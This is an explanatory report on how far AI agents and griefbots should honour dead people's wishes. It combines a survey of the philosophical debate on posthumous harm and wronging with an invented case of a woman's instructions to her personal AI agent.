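# How much weight AI systems should give the wishes of the dead

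## The question and the terms it needs

This report is about how much weight an AI system should give to what a dead person wanted. A wish of the dead here means a desire someone had, or an instruction they gave, while alive about what should happen after their death, such as who gets the house, whether to bury or cremate the body, or who may read the diaries. Relatives, courts and religious communities have long had to decide how far to follow such wishes. The makers and users of AI systems now have to decide too, because these systems have begun to manage people's accounts and to imitate people who have died.

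### Where the question comes up

For AI the question arises in three situations that have little in common apart from the dead person.

The most ordinary case is the death of someone who uses a personal AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts for one user, for example by sending email, paying bills or managing files. OpenAI and Meta now compete to offer such agents to consumers, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI calls its agents Dots, and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) describes them as assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities, such as watching an internet bill for increases. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot keeps working on a standing assignment after its user closes the app. A Dot can also sign in to websites with stored passwords,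 though purchases still need the user's approval, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

Presumably an assignment of this kind also continues after the user has died, until somebody cancels it or the subscription lapses. *The Unfinished Digital Estate* (Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe, 2026), a study for the OpenID Foundation, which writes technical standards for logging in to websites, found no agreed protocol for telling online services that a customer has died or for correcting a mistaken report. It also distinguishes acting *on behalf of* a person from acting *as* that person, a distinction that is lost when someone logs in with the person's stored password. In 2025 someone with access to the social media account of Gerry Connolly, a US congressman who had died, used it to promote a candidate for his vacant seat. An AI agent that holds its user's passwords could also act as the user after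 the user has died.

In other cases, people ask an AI system to speak as a dead person. A griefbot is an AI system that imitates a particular dead person in conversation. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* describes startups that build such simulations for family and friends from emails, photographs and voice recordings. Not all users are mourners. *His Name, Their Judgment* (2026) examines AI personas of dead experts, which people consult about events the expert never lived to see. One user of the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu described using a coding agent, with a package of instructions modelled on Zhang Xuefeng, to draw up a younger relative's university choices. Zhang was famous for giving this kind of advice. The answers still carry his reputation, but he can no longer correct them or refuse to give them.

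How an AI system responds when a user asks for such an imitation currently depends on the company that made the system. In preliminary tests, *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) found that ChatGPT declined to impersonate a dead person, while Replika, a companion chatbot, agreed. Two products are a small sample, and both have changed since, but the companies had evidently not settled on a common answer.

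The third situation concerns the values that developers give a system, and it need not involve any particular person's instructions. Developers who want an AI system to act on what people value must first decide which people. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is a well-known proposal for this choice. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that, under this proposal, an extremely advanced AI would do roughly what currently existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then agree. The words "currently existing" exclude the dead from the outset. Anyone who objects to this exclusion is claiming standing for the dead, meaning a place among those whose wishes or values count in a collective decision.

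### Three meanings of "weight"

People who disagree about how much weight to give a dead person's wish may disagree about whether it counts at all, how it compares with the claims of living people, or how long it continues to count. They can easily switch between these questions without noticing.

Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. Brod refused, and *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) points out that this is why the world has *The Trial*. Most readers are glad of it, but there are several ways to defend what Brod did. Perhaps Kafka's wish gave Brod no reason to do anything once Kafka was dead. Perhaps the wish did count, but the novels' value to living readers outweighed it. Or perhaps the wish bound Brod for a time, in which case he published too early and should have locked the papers away for a later generation to open.

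Settling one of these points does not settle the others. A request about a funeral may deserve a great deal of weight, but only for about a week. A donor's wish to have a name on a park bench deserves very little, yet a town might honour it for a century at almost no cost. A company that adopts the rule "our system respects the instructions of users who have died" has decided only that such instructions count. Its engineers would still need to know what the system should do when a widow objects, and whether it should still follow the instructions in forty years.

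### Wishes, interests and rights

A wish is something a person wants. An interest is something that makes the person's own life go better or worse. These often coincide, but someone can want a distant city's football team to win the cup and be no better off when it does. A right is a claim that gives other people a duty. Maybe a man has a right that nobody opens his letters, even if the person who opens them learns nothing and tells no one.

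The differences matter more once the person is dead. In *Posthumous Harm*, a survey of the debate, Heathwood (2026) imagines a man called Zed who wants cremation but whose survivors (the relatives, partners and friends a dead person leaves behind) bury him instead. Zed's wish has failed, but whether the burial is against his interests depends on what makes a life go well. If a life goes well when people get what they want, the burial may count as bad for Zed. If only pleasure and the absence of pain matter, it cannot be bad for him, because he feels nothing. Neither theory decides whether Zed had a right to cremation.

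Philosophers distinguish posthumous harm from posthumous wronging. Posthumous harm is something bad for a person that depends on events after their death. Posthumous wronging is failing in a duty owed to a dead person, whether or not it harms them. Heathwood notes that the most familiar way to wrong someone is to harm them wrongfully, and on some moral theories it is the only way. But the survivors who bury Zed might wrong him by breaking a promise or violating his rights, even if the burial does not change how good his life was. Ernest Partridge accepts that people can wrong the dead but denies that they can harm them. Fred Feldman suspects that nothing can *harm* a person who no longer exists, although later events can still be *bad for* them. In this report, "posthumous harm" covers both.

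The difference matters in practice for an AI system. If only harm matters, and nothing can harm the dead, deleting Zed's instructions is a problem only to the extent that it affects living people. If people can wrong the dead without harming them, a promise to Zed still matters even when no living person would notice if it were broken.

All this assumes that there is no afterlife. Heathwood assumes the same, because if people went on having experiences after death, later events could please or hurt them in the ordinary way and the puzzle would disappear. Heathwood also assumes that people stop existing when they die, rather than continuing for a while as corpses. Neither assumption makes religious wishes less important as wishes. A woman who pays for prayers for her soul has still asked for them, whether or not they achieve anything.

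Whether death itself is bad for the person who dies is also a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), revised in July 2026, discusses it separately from whether later events can harm the dead. The Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because everything good or bad for us lies in sensation and death ends sensation. The usual reply is that death can be bad by depriving a person of good years. Someone can accept this reply and still deny posthumous harm. They could say that an early death deprived the woman of twenty years of life, but that the publication of her diaries the following spring did her no further harm.

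### Wills, executors and trusts

People can give some of their wishes legal form in a will, a document that directs who receives their property after death. Each gift in a will is a bequest. The executor has legal authority to carry out the will and settle the estate, which means collecting what the dead person owned, paying the debts and handing over the rest, after which the role ends.

A trust can last much longer. In a trust, one person, the settlor, hands property to another, the trustee, to hold for someone else, the beneficiary. A grandfather might transfer a flat to a solicitor, who lets it and spends the rent on a granddaughter's schooling. The trust can continue after the grandfather dies, though the law limits what wills and trusts can do, and often how long a trust can last.

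Agency law deals with people who act for others. The person an agent acts for, whether the agent is human or AI, is the principal. The legal scholar Kolt (2026) uses agency law to analyse AI personal assistants and finds familiar problems: the agent may have information its principal lacks, it has discretion, and its loyalty may be in doubt. A trustee's duties are heavier. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees*, a trustee must act continuously, without waiting for instructions, and may have to answer to people who never agreed to the arrangement. The article claims that OpenClaw, an AI agent with wide access to its user's accounts and computer, resembles a trustee in these respects. The resemblance doesn't make the software a trustee in law, but it suggests why the principal's death is awkward, since a trustee's work may begin only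 then.

Many wishes concern things that a will handles badly or not at all. One example is digital remains, which are the messages, photographs, recordings, accounts and other data that a person leaves behind. A will can name someone to look after them, but Flanagan and colleagues point out that the appointment has no effect if the company holding the data doesn't recognise it or can't verify it. Privacy law gives little help either. Van Kempen and colleagues found that the main privacy statutes, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, generally do not cover the dead, and that only the living can exercise the rights to see, correct or delete personal data.

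### Maria's instructions

An invented case puts these pieces together. Maria dies at seventy-four. For several years she has used a personal AI agent with access to her email, her bank account and an archive of letters, photographs and recordings. She has left it five instructions:

- Pay the bequests in her will.
- Delete her private letters.
- Give money to a chapel every year, for ever.
- Let no machine imitate her voice.
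- Keep her grandmother's ceremonial songs, which are among the recordings, from outsiders, as her community requires.

Maria's daughter, who has not slept properly since the funeral, wants a griefbot. The archive holds hundreds of hours of Maria talking, which is enough to build one.

The instructions are written alike but raise different difficulties. The law supports the bequests, but it makes Maria's executor responsible for paying them, and she never appointed the agent as her executor. Deleting the letters would be quick and irreversible, some of them are from people who are still alive, and the daughter may want to read them. The chapel payments are small, but they are meant to continue for ever, and the money would otherwise go to Maria's heirs and then to theirs. The instruction about her voice conflicts with her daughter's request. The rule about the songs existed before Maria was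 born and other people still live by it, so it isn't obvious that she could have released the agent from it.

The agent also can't simply hand everything to the next of kin. Flanagan and colleagues warn that legal defaults often treat kinship as a substitute for consent, and can give relatives access to messages the dead person never meant to share. They also warn that rules built around individual choice can ignore traditions in which the decision belongs to the family or the wider community. Maria's case has both problems, because she wanted the letters kept private from her family and wanted her community's decisions about the songs to be followed.

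Some real people make requests similar to Maria's. Hu and Long built a website on which visitors draft instructions for an imagined AI executor that would outlive them. The site is a speculative design exercise that only simulates the executor, so no will drafted there takes effect. Some Buddhist participants asked for giving that would continue through their future lives. Christian participants tended to let the agent speak *about* them but forbade it to speak *as* them. One person wanted it to go on retouching their photographs forever, so as not to "look worse dead than I did alive". These early observations from an unfinished study can't show how common such wishes are, but they do show that some people, given the chance, will ask a machine for perpetual service.

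### Four views and the disputes that follow

Four views of what the living owe the dead bear on Maria's case. The first is that the living can harm or wrong the dead, so cloning Maria's voice would be an offence against Maria herself. The second is that the wishes of the dead should be kept because the living benefit from knowing that others will keep theirs. The third, more sceptical view is that the world belongs to the people now living, who should tightly limit dead-hand control, meaning a dead person's continuing control over property or people through legal instructions. The fourth is that the dead remain members of a community, though death changes their place in it.

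These views give different answers to practical questions. Does an AI agent's duty to its user end when the user dies? Where the instructions don't cover a case, can a system exercise substituted judgement, deciding for Maria by asking what she would have chosen? Whose permission does anyone need to make an AI speak as her, and should her daughter's grief outweigh her refusal? Should her chapel payments face stricter limits because the machine making them will never retire or lose interest? And when people choose an AI system's values, should Maria or her grandmother have any say?

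## The view that the dead can be harmed or wronged

If Maria's instruction about her voice counts for her own sake, her agent has a reason to refuse the griefbot even if every living person would be better off with it. Steven Luper rejects the view that events after death are harmless to us. If that view were true, he argues in an article also called *Posthumous Harm* (2004), it would be irrational to care how our reputations or projects will fare once we are gone, and other people would have a strong initial case for setting aside whatever we asked them to do with our possessions. Joel Feinberg, George Pitcher and David Boonin also reject the view, and the four have built much of the modern case that a dead person's wishes matter for that person's sake.

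### The argument from unfelt harm

The most important argument for posthumous harm starts with people who are alive. Aristotle alluded to it when he reported a common belief that good and evil can come to a dead man just as they can to a living man who is unaware of them. Heathwood finds the modern version as early as an essay by Feinberg from 1974 and sets it out roughly like this:

1. An event can be bad for someone even if it makes no difference to anything they experience.
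2. If that is possible, an event that happens after someone's death can be bad for them.
3. So an event that happens after someone's death can be bad for them.

Anyone who rejects premise 1 accepts the Experience Requirement, the principle that nothing is good or bad for a person unless it affects their experience. The test is whether the person's experience would have been different if the event had not happened. The principle has obvious appeal. Shelly Kagan asks how something could really benefit a woman if it never "touches" her.

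Thomas Nagel's counterexample to the Experience Requirement is a man whose friends betray him, mock him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely to his face. He never finds out and never suffers. If the requirement is true, nothing bad has happened to him, which is hard to believe. Dees (2019), in *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis*, follows Nagel's explanation that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, so it must have been bad before anyone discovered it.

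Robert Nozick's experience machine tests the same principle. A person floats in a tank while electrodes supply any experience they like, such as writing a great novel. A life in the real world could feel exactly the same from the inside, but the novel would exist. Many people judge that the real life would be better for them, but the Experience Requirement implies that the two lives are equally good. In Dees's variation, Robin secretly connects Reginald to the machine, and Reginald lives and dies believing that he has a happy marriage and a Nobel Prize. Dees thinks that Robin has harmed him profoundly.

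Some sceptics accept that an undiscovered betrayal doesn't harm the person betrayed. Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, imagines that his wife is cheating on him and concludes that she wrongs him but doesn't harm him, provided he never finds out. James Stacey Taylor, who also denies posthumous harm, argues that the betrayal does harm the betrayed man, because he would have lived differently had he known. Dees replies that by this test a girl at his high school, who would have gone out with him if he had asked, harmed him by not telling him. The test would also allow posthumous harm, because an author who knew how readers would receive a book in a hundred years might write it differently now.

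These cases make the Experience Requirement harder to accept, but they don't refute it. Dees accepts it for a person's moment-to-moment well-being but rejects it for the person's life as a whole, which can be hollow even when every moment is pleasant. That may concede more than Dees intends, since a sceptic can answer that only well-being is good or bad *for the person*.

Premise 2 extends the argument from the living to the dead. Feinberg suggested that the law rarely recognises a dead man's interest in his reputation because of the maxim that what a dead man doesn't know can't hurt him. If the maxim is false of the living, it can hardly settle the matter for the dead. A case that Dees adapts from Jeff McMahan makes the difference between harming the living and harming the dead seem small. Margaret has built up a software company, and a former employee called Lars sabotages it. The company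 collapses when she is a few weeks from dying of cancer, so her friends keep the news from her. If it had collapsed a few weeks after her death instead, her experience would have been the same, and so would the ruin of her life's work. Someone who thinks that Lars harmed the dying woman needs to explain why he wouldn't also have harmed her in the second case.

### What is bad for Zed about the burial

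The argument from unfelt harm is meant to show that posthumous harm is possible, without explaining what the harm consists in. The standard explanation is the desire-frustration account. On this account, a state of affairs posthumously harms someone when, and because, it meets two conditions:

- it obtains after the person is dead;
- it frustrates a desire of that person.

A desire counts as satisfied when the thing wanted comes about and as frustrated when it doesn't, whether or not anyone feels satisfied or frustrated. Zed's burial meets both conditions, so it harmed him. The frustration of his desire is itself the harm, even if the burial had no other bad effect on anyone.

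Pitcher, Luper, Boonin and, in his later work, Feinberg all defend versions of this account. It requires only that frustrated desires are among the bad things in a life, not that satisfied desires are the only good ones.

Even so, the view that frustrating a person's desires harms them seems to count too much as harm. Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit's knowing. The recovery doesn't plausibly make Parfit's own life go better. Parfit's remedy is to count only desires about oneself or one's own life, and Zed's wish about his own remains seems to qualify. Another remedy is to count aims, which are things a person has tried to bring about. Zed's wish qualifies here too, because he made it known. A separate restriction excludes desires for things not worth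 wanting, such as setting fire to a cat for fun.

Mark Overvold, who also thinks that a good life is one in which people get what they want, counts only desires for events that can occur solely while the person exists. This rule excludes Zed's desire and every other desire about what happens after death. Overvold adopted it because he could not see how events after death could contribute to a person's self-interest. Heathwood concludes that we may not be able to work out the true theory of well-being first and then apply it to the dead, because our views about the dead are part of the evidence for the theory. Richard Brandt's observation that people ignore desires they have outgrown is also awkward for the desire-based account, since the dead no longer have any desires.

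Some defenders hold that certain things are bad for people whatever they want. Barbara Baum Levenbook argues that degradation is one of them. Her example is the sexual abuse of a woman in a coma, and she extends the point to the abuse of a corpse. Immanuel Kant similarly wrote that someone who spreads a false and evil story about him a century later "injures me right now". This approach could protect people who left no relevant wish, which is useful when a technology is new. A singer who died in 1950 can't have had a view about voice cloning, though she may have had one about her dignity. But defenders must say which things are bad for people regardless of their attitudes, and critics such as Peter Railton find it alienating to tell a person that something is good or bad for them when they could never be brought to care about it.

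### The missing subject

An obvious reason to treat the two versions of Margaret's story differently is that when the company collapses after her death, she isn't there for Lars to harm. Franchitti's *I Owe It to Her* quotes Pitcher's own statement of this difficulty, that the dead, if they exist at all, are "so much dust". Nagel's betrayed man, by contrast, existed when he was betrayed, though he knew nothing of it.

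Philosophers call this the problem of the missing subject. It rests on the Existence Requirement: an event can be intrinsically bad for someone at a given time only if that person exists then. "Intrinsically bad" means bad in itself, not because of what it leads to. Without the word "intrinsically", the principle would be false. If a company dumps toxic waste near a house where a child called Jules will be born in two years, the dumping may harm Jules even though he doesn't exist yet. His illness is what is bad in itself, and he exists when he has it. Zed's burial doesn't lead to a later illness, or anything like it, that could be bad in itself for Zed.

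Defenders of posthumous harm have four replies, which differ over when the harm takes place.

Most defenders of this view say that the harm takes place before death. Zed existed while he wanted cremation, and he was worse off then because he had a desire that was going to fail. This answer satisfies the Existence Requirement but seems to let the burial change the past.

Others place the harm after death and look for something that outlasts the person and can be harmed in their place. Feinberg at first proposed the dead person's interests, then withdrew the idea in 1984 because it made each interest sound like "a little person in its own right". Daniel Sperling has proposed a non-material "Human Subject" that always exists, and Christopher Frugé once suggested that people continue as abstract objects. Heathwood asks how a dead person could become such a thing, and how it could fare well or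 badly without being conscious. Relatives are no better as substitutes because, according to *Contextual Exceptionalism After Death*, an article on the use of dead patients' health data in research, some people leave none.

Dees instead treats a life, in the sense in which a biographer writes one, as an object like a sculpture. When Laszlo Toth damaged Michelangelo's *Pietà* with a hammer in 1972, he also damaged a project of Michelangelo's life at that time. Philippa Foot wrote of Friedrich Nietzsche's misfortunes after death, when his sister twisted his unpublished manuscripts to serve an antisemitism he loathed. But a life in this sense is distinct from the person who lived it, and Raymond Belliotti, who also thinks later events can diminish someone's biographical life, concludes that they don't harm the person. Dees is inclined to say that they harm the person indirectly, but his case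 for a duty is based on respect for what people make of their lives and doesn't depend on that claim.

Harriet Baber, and Frugé in later work, place the harm after death. They reject the Existence Requirement and hold that Zed is worse off after death although Zed no longer exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with a parallel view about death. It may be true that Socrates now lacks joy, but it makes no sense to ask how well off he is now, because he, like a bag of concrete, has no level of well-being, not even zero. Dating the harm to the event also gives odd results for the living. Heathwood imagines Fabienne, a new baseball fan who wants the Los Angeles Dodgers to have won the 2018 World Series, which they lost. If the harm occurs when the desired event should have happened, Fabienne was worse off in 2018, before she cared about baseball.

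The remaining reply is that the harm does not happen at any particular time. This works fairly well for death itself. Calling Sam's death bad for him means comparing his actual life with the longer one he would have had, and the encyclopedia likens such a comparison to the fact that 6 is less than 7, which is true at all times. But headaches are bad for people while they have them, and ridiculing a living person behind their back seems bad for them when it happens. Heathwood finds it coherent but dubiously ad hoc to make an exception only for ridicule of the dead.

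### Pitcher and the last cigarette

The reply that places harm before death is the most popular of the four, and Pitcher's 1984 article is its classic defence. In Hauskeller's summary, Pitcher separates the post-mortem person, who is now dust, from the ante-mortem person, who was once alive. Events after death can harm only the ante-mortem person. Pitcher's example is the philosopher Bishop Berkeley, whose son William died at fourteen. Suppose an inherited condition made William's early death inevitable. Then for as long as William lived, Berkeley had a son who was going to die young. Pitcher thinks this was a misfortune for Berkeley whether or not he knew it, and would have been even if Berkeley had died first.

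None of this requires backward causation, meaning a later event that causes something earlier. Heathwood shows why with the example of Mia, who announces while smoking that this is the last cigarette she will ever smoke. Five years later she has another, which makes it the case that the earlier cigarette was not her last. The relapse could make her announcement false because the announcement was about the future, but it had no causal effect on the earlier cigarette.

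Zed's desire to be cremated was also about the future. When his survivors bury him, they make it true that the desire he had while alive was frustrated, just as Mia's relapse made it true that her cigarette wasn't her last. If we accept the principle that anyone who has a frustrated desire is worse off while having it, then Zed was worse off while he was alive and wanted cremation. Taylor accepts that later events can make earlier claims true or false, but he thinks defenders still have to show that this is equally unproblematic for harm. Heathwood's answer, which seems right, is that the step from frustration to harm only applies the principle about frustrated desires. One can reject that principle, but it doesn't introduce a new kind of cause.

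Hauskeller objects that the future is open. If it is already true during an author's lifetime that someone will destroy her masterpiece after her death, then nobody could save it, and everything that happens must happen. If the future is open, it isn't yet true that someone will destroy the book, so this can't yet harm her. Heathwood allows for this. Someone who denies that claims about an open future are already true can say that the author's desire becomes frustrated only when someone destroys the book. That position may have other serious problems, but it doesn't involve backward causation.

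Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* applies the same reasoning to people who have not yet been born. In its example, a ruler called King Blight creates economic conditions in 1900 that make Mrs White's laundromat fail in 2020. The article argues that, on Pitcher's view, he has thwarted her interests before she has any. This is less strange than it sounds, because Pitcher can say that she is worse off when she wants the business to succeed, long after 1900, and a cause can come before its victim's birth, as the toxic waste did for Jules.

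The main difficulty is saying when the harm occurs. On Pitcher's view, as the encyclopedia describes it, posthumous slander makes a man worse off exactly when he wants his reputation to stay intact. By the same reasoning, Zed was already worse off on a cheerful morning twenty years before his death, provided that he wanted cremation then. Luper grants that people don't usually think they have got what they want until it happens. David Velleman objects that we think of how well someone is doing now as a fact about the present, without reference to the future.

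Hauskeller adds that on Pitcher's view no life is ever complete. If an author's work perishes after her death, her life turns out to have been a bad one, but if somebody finds a copy two centuries later and she becomes famous, it was a good life after all. A thousand years later, everyone may have forgotten her again. Pitcher can reply that her life had the same value all along and only other people's knowledge of it changed, but then nobody could ever say with confidence how well anyone's life had gone.

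### Reasons, rights and respect

Another argument for posthumous harm begins with how people think they should behave. Levenbook notes that people resist the idea of posthumous wrongs, such as slander, less than they resist the idea of posthumous harms. If harm is the best explanation of these wrongs, that is evidence for harm. Heathwood calls this the argument from posthumous reasons:

1. Some possible acts are such that we have a reason not to do them, and the reason is that they would harm a dead person.
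2. If there are such acts, posthumous harm is possible.
3. So posthumous harm is possible.

The argument needs an example that fits premise 1. Dees describes Tyrone, who dies in a car accident at twenty-seven, having never shown any interest in having children. His mother, Carla, has always wanted grandchildren, so she tells the doctors to retrieve his sperm and plans to pay a surrogate. If only living people's interests count, Tyrone's indifference has no bearing on what the doctors should do. It is also hard to argue that Carla is undermining a practice others rely on, because almost nobody has thought about such cases or expects anything in particular. For anyone who still feels that she is acting wrongly, the straightforward explanation is that she is wronging Tyrone.

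But she might wrong Tyrone without harming him. Heathwood suggests that Zed's survivors might be breaking a promise, violating a right, treating his property in a way he never agreed to, or following a principle that one couldn't want everyone to follow. If any of these explains why they should cremate him, his case doesn't support premise 1. Hauskeller compares wronging people to remembering them, which we can do in their absence, and harming them to kicking them, which requires their presence. Someone who believes that only harm could explain duties to the dead, and who finds posthumous harm absurd, may still conclude that there are no such duties. And if people have to exist to be harmed, perhaps they also have to exist to have their rights violated.

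Whether appealing to rights avoids the question of harm depends on what a right is. *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins* (Bowen 2022) discusses claim-rights. Zed has a claim-right to cremation if and only if his survivors owe him a duty to cremate him. According to the will theory of rights, they owe him this duty only if he has some control over it, such as the power to waive it. The dead have no such power, so the will theory has trouble counting them as right-holders. According to the interest theory, what matters is that the duty protects his interests.

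Interest theorists disagree about how closely a right-holder's interest must be connected to the corresponding duty. Joseph Raz holds that a person has a right only if their interest is a sufficient reason to place someone else under a duty. Matthew Kramer requires only that the duty serve the right-holder's interests, even if something else justifies it. On Raz's version, Maria's interest in her own voice would have to be strong enough to place her daughter under a duty. On Kramer's, if a legislature banned unauthorised voice clones purely to prevent fraud, Maria could still have a right under the ban, as long as it also protected an interest of hers.

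On either version, Maria must have interests, and Bowen argues that the dead have them for much the same reason that the living do. Kramer also concludes that the dead have interests, but bases this on the ways they figure in the lives of the living, which Bowen thinks is the wrong basis. Bowen previously held the opposite view, and argued against posthumous harm in a 2015 discussion.

The interest theory therefore weakens the objection from rights. A philosopher who uses it to explain why Zed has a right to cremation has granted that he has interests, which is most of what defenders of posthumous harm claim. Anyone who accepts the duty but denies the interests has to base the duty on something else, such as respect. Dees, following Kant, argues that people's choices deserve respect because they come from rational beings, and that their lives deserve respect for the same reason, even after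 they die.

Even if the dead have no rights, we may still have duties concerning them. Bowen points out that we might have a duty not to disturb a grave without owing that duty to the person buried there. But we could no longer say that a grave robber wrongs the dead, so we would have no grounds for resenting the robber on their behalf.

### Which wishes count for more

On Pitcher's definition, as Hauskeller reports it, an event harms people when it goes against one or more of their more important desires and interests, so defying a whim does no harm. The restrictions that exclude Parfit's stranger also favour wishes about a person's own body, name, work or family over wishes about the world at large. How firmly someone held a wish should matter too, although this has less theoretical support. If Zed was worse off whenever he had a desire that was going to fail, then a wish he kept for forty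 years affected more of his life than one he formed in his last week. It would be odd to calculate harm by adding up the hours, but defying a settled wish does seem more likely to count as harm.

Dees's main test is how central a wish was to the person's life. In one case, Antonio has told his family all his life that he wants his body buried intact. When he dies, his wife, Claire, authorises the doctors to take his organs, reasoning that he no longer has interests and that other people need the organs. John Harris would defend her because he thinks nobody is entitled to have their corpse kept whole when other people will die as a result. Dees replies that for some people an intact body is part of their religion or their sense of who they are, and that ignoring such wishes does great harm to what they tried to make of their lives. He leaves open the possibility that the patients' need could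 be urgent enough to outweigh Antonio's wish, but he objects to giving that wish no weight.

Even a central wish has limits. Margaret may have longed for her daughter Monica to take over the company, but her wish gave Monica only a small reason to do so while Margaret was alive, and Dees thinks that reason may be even smaller after her death. William Marsh Rice wanted the institute he founded in Houston to charge no tuition and admit only white people. The trustees of what became Rice University dropped both conditions. Dees thinks they were right, because Rice's broader intention to create an excellent university mattered more than his explicit terms.

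Defenders of posthumous harm disagree about how long a wish keeps its weight. Dees thinks the weight fades, because at some point Margaret's company is merely descended from the one she built, and its failure would hardly affect her life. *The INTEGRITY guidelines*, which cover research involving dead organ donors, similarly allow that ethical considerations can become more or less relevant as time passes after a death. Pitcher's account gives no obvious reason for the weight to fade. Whether Maria's chapel payments stop after one year or eighty, any harm falls on the same years of her life, when she wanted the payments to continue forever.

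Placing the harm in the past raises another doubt about its weight. Parfit imagines a patient who either had ten hours of agony yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow, with no memory of either. Most of us would hope for the ten hours, because they would be over. If we may care that much less about past harms, Zed's survivors could admit that they are adding a harm to his life and still see little reason to stop. Heathwood doubts that the comparison settles the matter, because outsiders might not share the patient's preference, and that preference is less clearly rational when the harm is a failed desire rather than a pain.

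The size of the harm is also unsettled. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, thought it "a very unfriendly doctrine" that the fortunes of descendants and friends make no difference to the dead. But he concluded that any effect on the dead is probably weak and negligible, and in any case can't make a happy person unhappy. Dees speaks of great harm to Antonio's life project. The desire-frustration account is compatible with either estimate. It gives Maria's agent some grounds for ranking her refusal of a voice clone above a passing wish about the flowers at her funeral, but no way to weigh that refusal against her daughter's sleepless nights.

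## The view that wishes are kept for the sake of the living

Someone can deny that Maria has any interests left and still want her agent to follow her instructions. Ernest Partridge takes roughly this position about the dead in general. He thinks that nothing we do can harm the dead, but that it is still wrong to break promises to them or overturn their wills, for reasons that concern the living. On this view, Maria's refusal of a voice clone matters because of what ignoring it would do to living people who are making their own arrangements.

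### The case against interests after death

Partridge argues against Feinberg but borrows his principle that a being with no awareness, beliefs, desires or aims has no interests and so can't be harmed. Feinberg thought that interests could nevertheless outlast the person, because an interest is fulfilled when the thing wanted comes about, whether or not anyone takes pleasure in it. Partridge agrees about fulfilment but replies that after death nobody is left to have the interest. To have an interest in something is to stand to gain or lose by it, and Maria no longer stands to gain or lose anything. Partridge allows that unborn people have interests, though they don't exist either, because what we do to the environment now will affect how their lives go, whereas he thinks nothing can now change any moment of Maria's life.

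This leaves the problem of undiscovered betrayals. Partridge admits that he can't find a logical difference between slandering a dead man and slandering a living man who never hears of it and never feels its effects, so he concludes that neither man is harmed. He knows this sounds absurd and suggests two reasons why. Readers of the example can't quite believe that the lies will never get back to the victim. They also know about the slander when he doesn't, so they judge his life from a position he never occupies. This explanation is fair for gossip, which tends to spread, but less convincing for the sabotage of Margaret's company, which her friends kept from her until she died.

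Christopher Belshaw reaches the same conclusion from his definition of harm. He holds that harming people means causing an adverse change in them or preventing a beneficial one, and that a change in what others think of them doesn't count. Such a harm can go unnoticed. Philosophy Now gives the example of someone who catches a fatal disease and is killed by a bus a year later, before any symptoms appear. Belshaw can call the disease a harm because it changed the person's body. He also thinks that death harms us, in the ordinary way. But slander changes only the slandered person's relation to other people, whether that person is alive or dead.

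Joan Callahan attacks the reply that posthumous harm happens to people while they are still alive. If an undertaker's negligence at a burial harmed the dead person before death, then the undertaker was apparently to blame before doing anything wrong. As Heathwood notes, Belliotti has a good answer: we can date the blame from the burial even if we date the harm earlier. James Stacey Taylor goes further than Partridge and denies that anyone can even wrong the dead.

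Parfit thinks that the cure of the stranger he met once is too remote from his own life to improve it, and Mark Overvold thinks the same of anything that happens after a person's death. Those who believe the dead can be harmed reply that Zed's wish was about Zed. This reply works better for a wish to be cremated than for most legacies. A woman who leaves her savings to a rainforest wants something for the forest, just as Parfit wanted something for the stranger. Thwarting her wish may still harm her if what matters is that she tried to fulfill it, but then it would not harm someone who wanted the same thing just as much and never acted on the wish.

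### The boy and the roller coaster

Richard Brandt imagines that his six-year-old son has decided to celebrate turning fifty by riding a roller coaster. Brandt thinks someone planning for the boy's lifetime well-being can ignore this desire, just as people ignore desires they have outgrown. Zed's wish is also a past desire by the time anyone can act on it.

The novelist Julian Barnes had much the same argument with his brother, a philosopher, when their mother died. The Common Reader's *What Do We Owe Our Dead?* quotes a passage from Barnes's memoir in which the brother says that acting on what she would have wanted is as irrational as attending to his own past desires. Barnes replied, among other things, that they had to do *something*, which at least allows her wishes to decide between options that are otherwise equal.

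One explanation of why the boy's wish doesn't matter is that desires count only if the person still has them when the time comes. If someone hopes for a dry match tomorrow, rain is bad for them only if they still want it dry during the match. This explains the roller coaster case, but it also implies that Zed's wish about his funeral doesn't count, because he won't want anything by then.

A defender of posthumous harm can say instead that some desires depend on their own persistence. For example, people who want to go for a walk later usually want it only if they still feel like walking. The boy's desire for the ride is probably like this, but Zed's desire for cremation isn't, because nobody wants to be cremated only on the condition that they still want it when they are dead. However, a stubborn boy might insist that he wants the ride at fifty even if he no longer wants it by then. The defender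 must then say that missing the ride would be bad for him to some extent, which Heathwood finds implausible.

*Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (Asker, 2024) explains how David Boonin tries to make this easier to accept. In Boonin's example, Chris wanted rock music on his fiftieth birthday for years, but a week beforehand he came to prefer easy listening. If his friends play easy listening, they satisfy the desires he has from then on, so they make the rest of his life go better. They also leave a long-held desire unsatisfied, so in that respect they make his life as a whole go worse. Boonin thinks the second claim sounds absurd only when we confuse it with a claim about the rest of Chris's life.

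Asker describes a case where this distinction doesn't help. Andy wants someone to read Maya Angelou's "Still I Rise" at his eightieth birthday party. After careful thought he changes his mind and asks for her "On Aging", whatever he may feel on the day. Then a stroke leaves him unable to have any view about poetry. Neither poem can satisfy or frustrate any desire he still has, and each satisfies one past desire and frustrates the other. If the two desires were equally strong, his family might as well toss a coin. Yet Asker thinks Andy would have a reasonable complaint if they chose the poem he had rejected.

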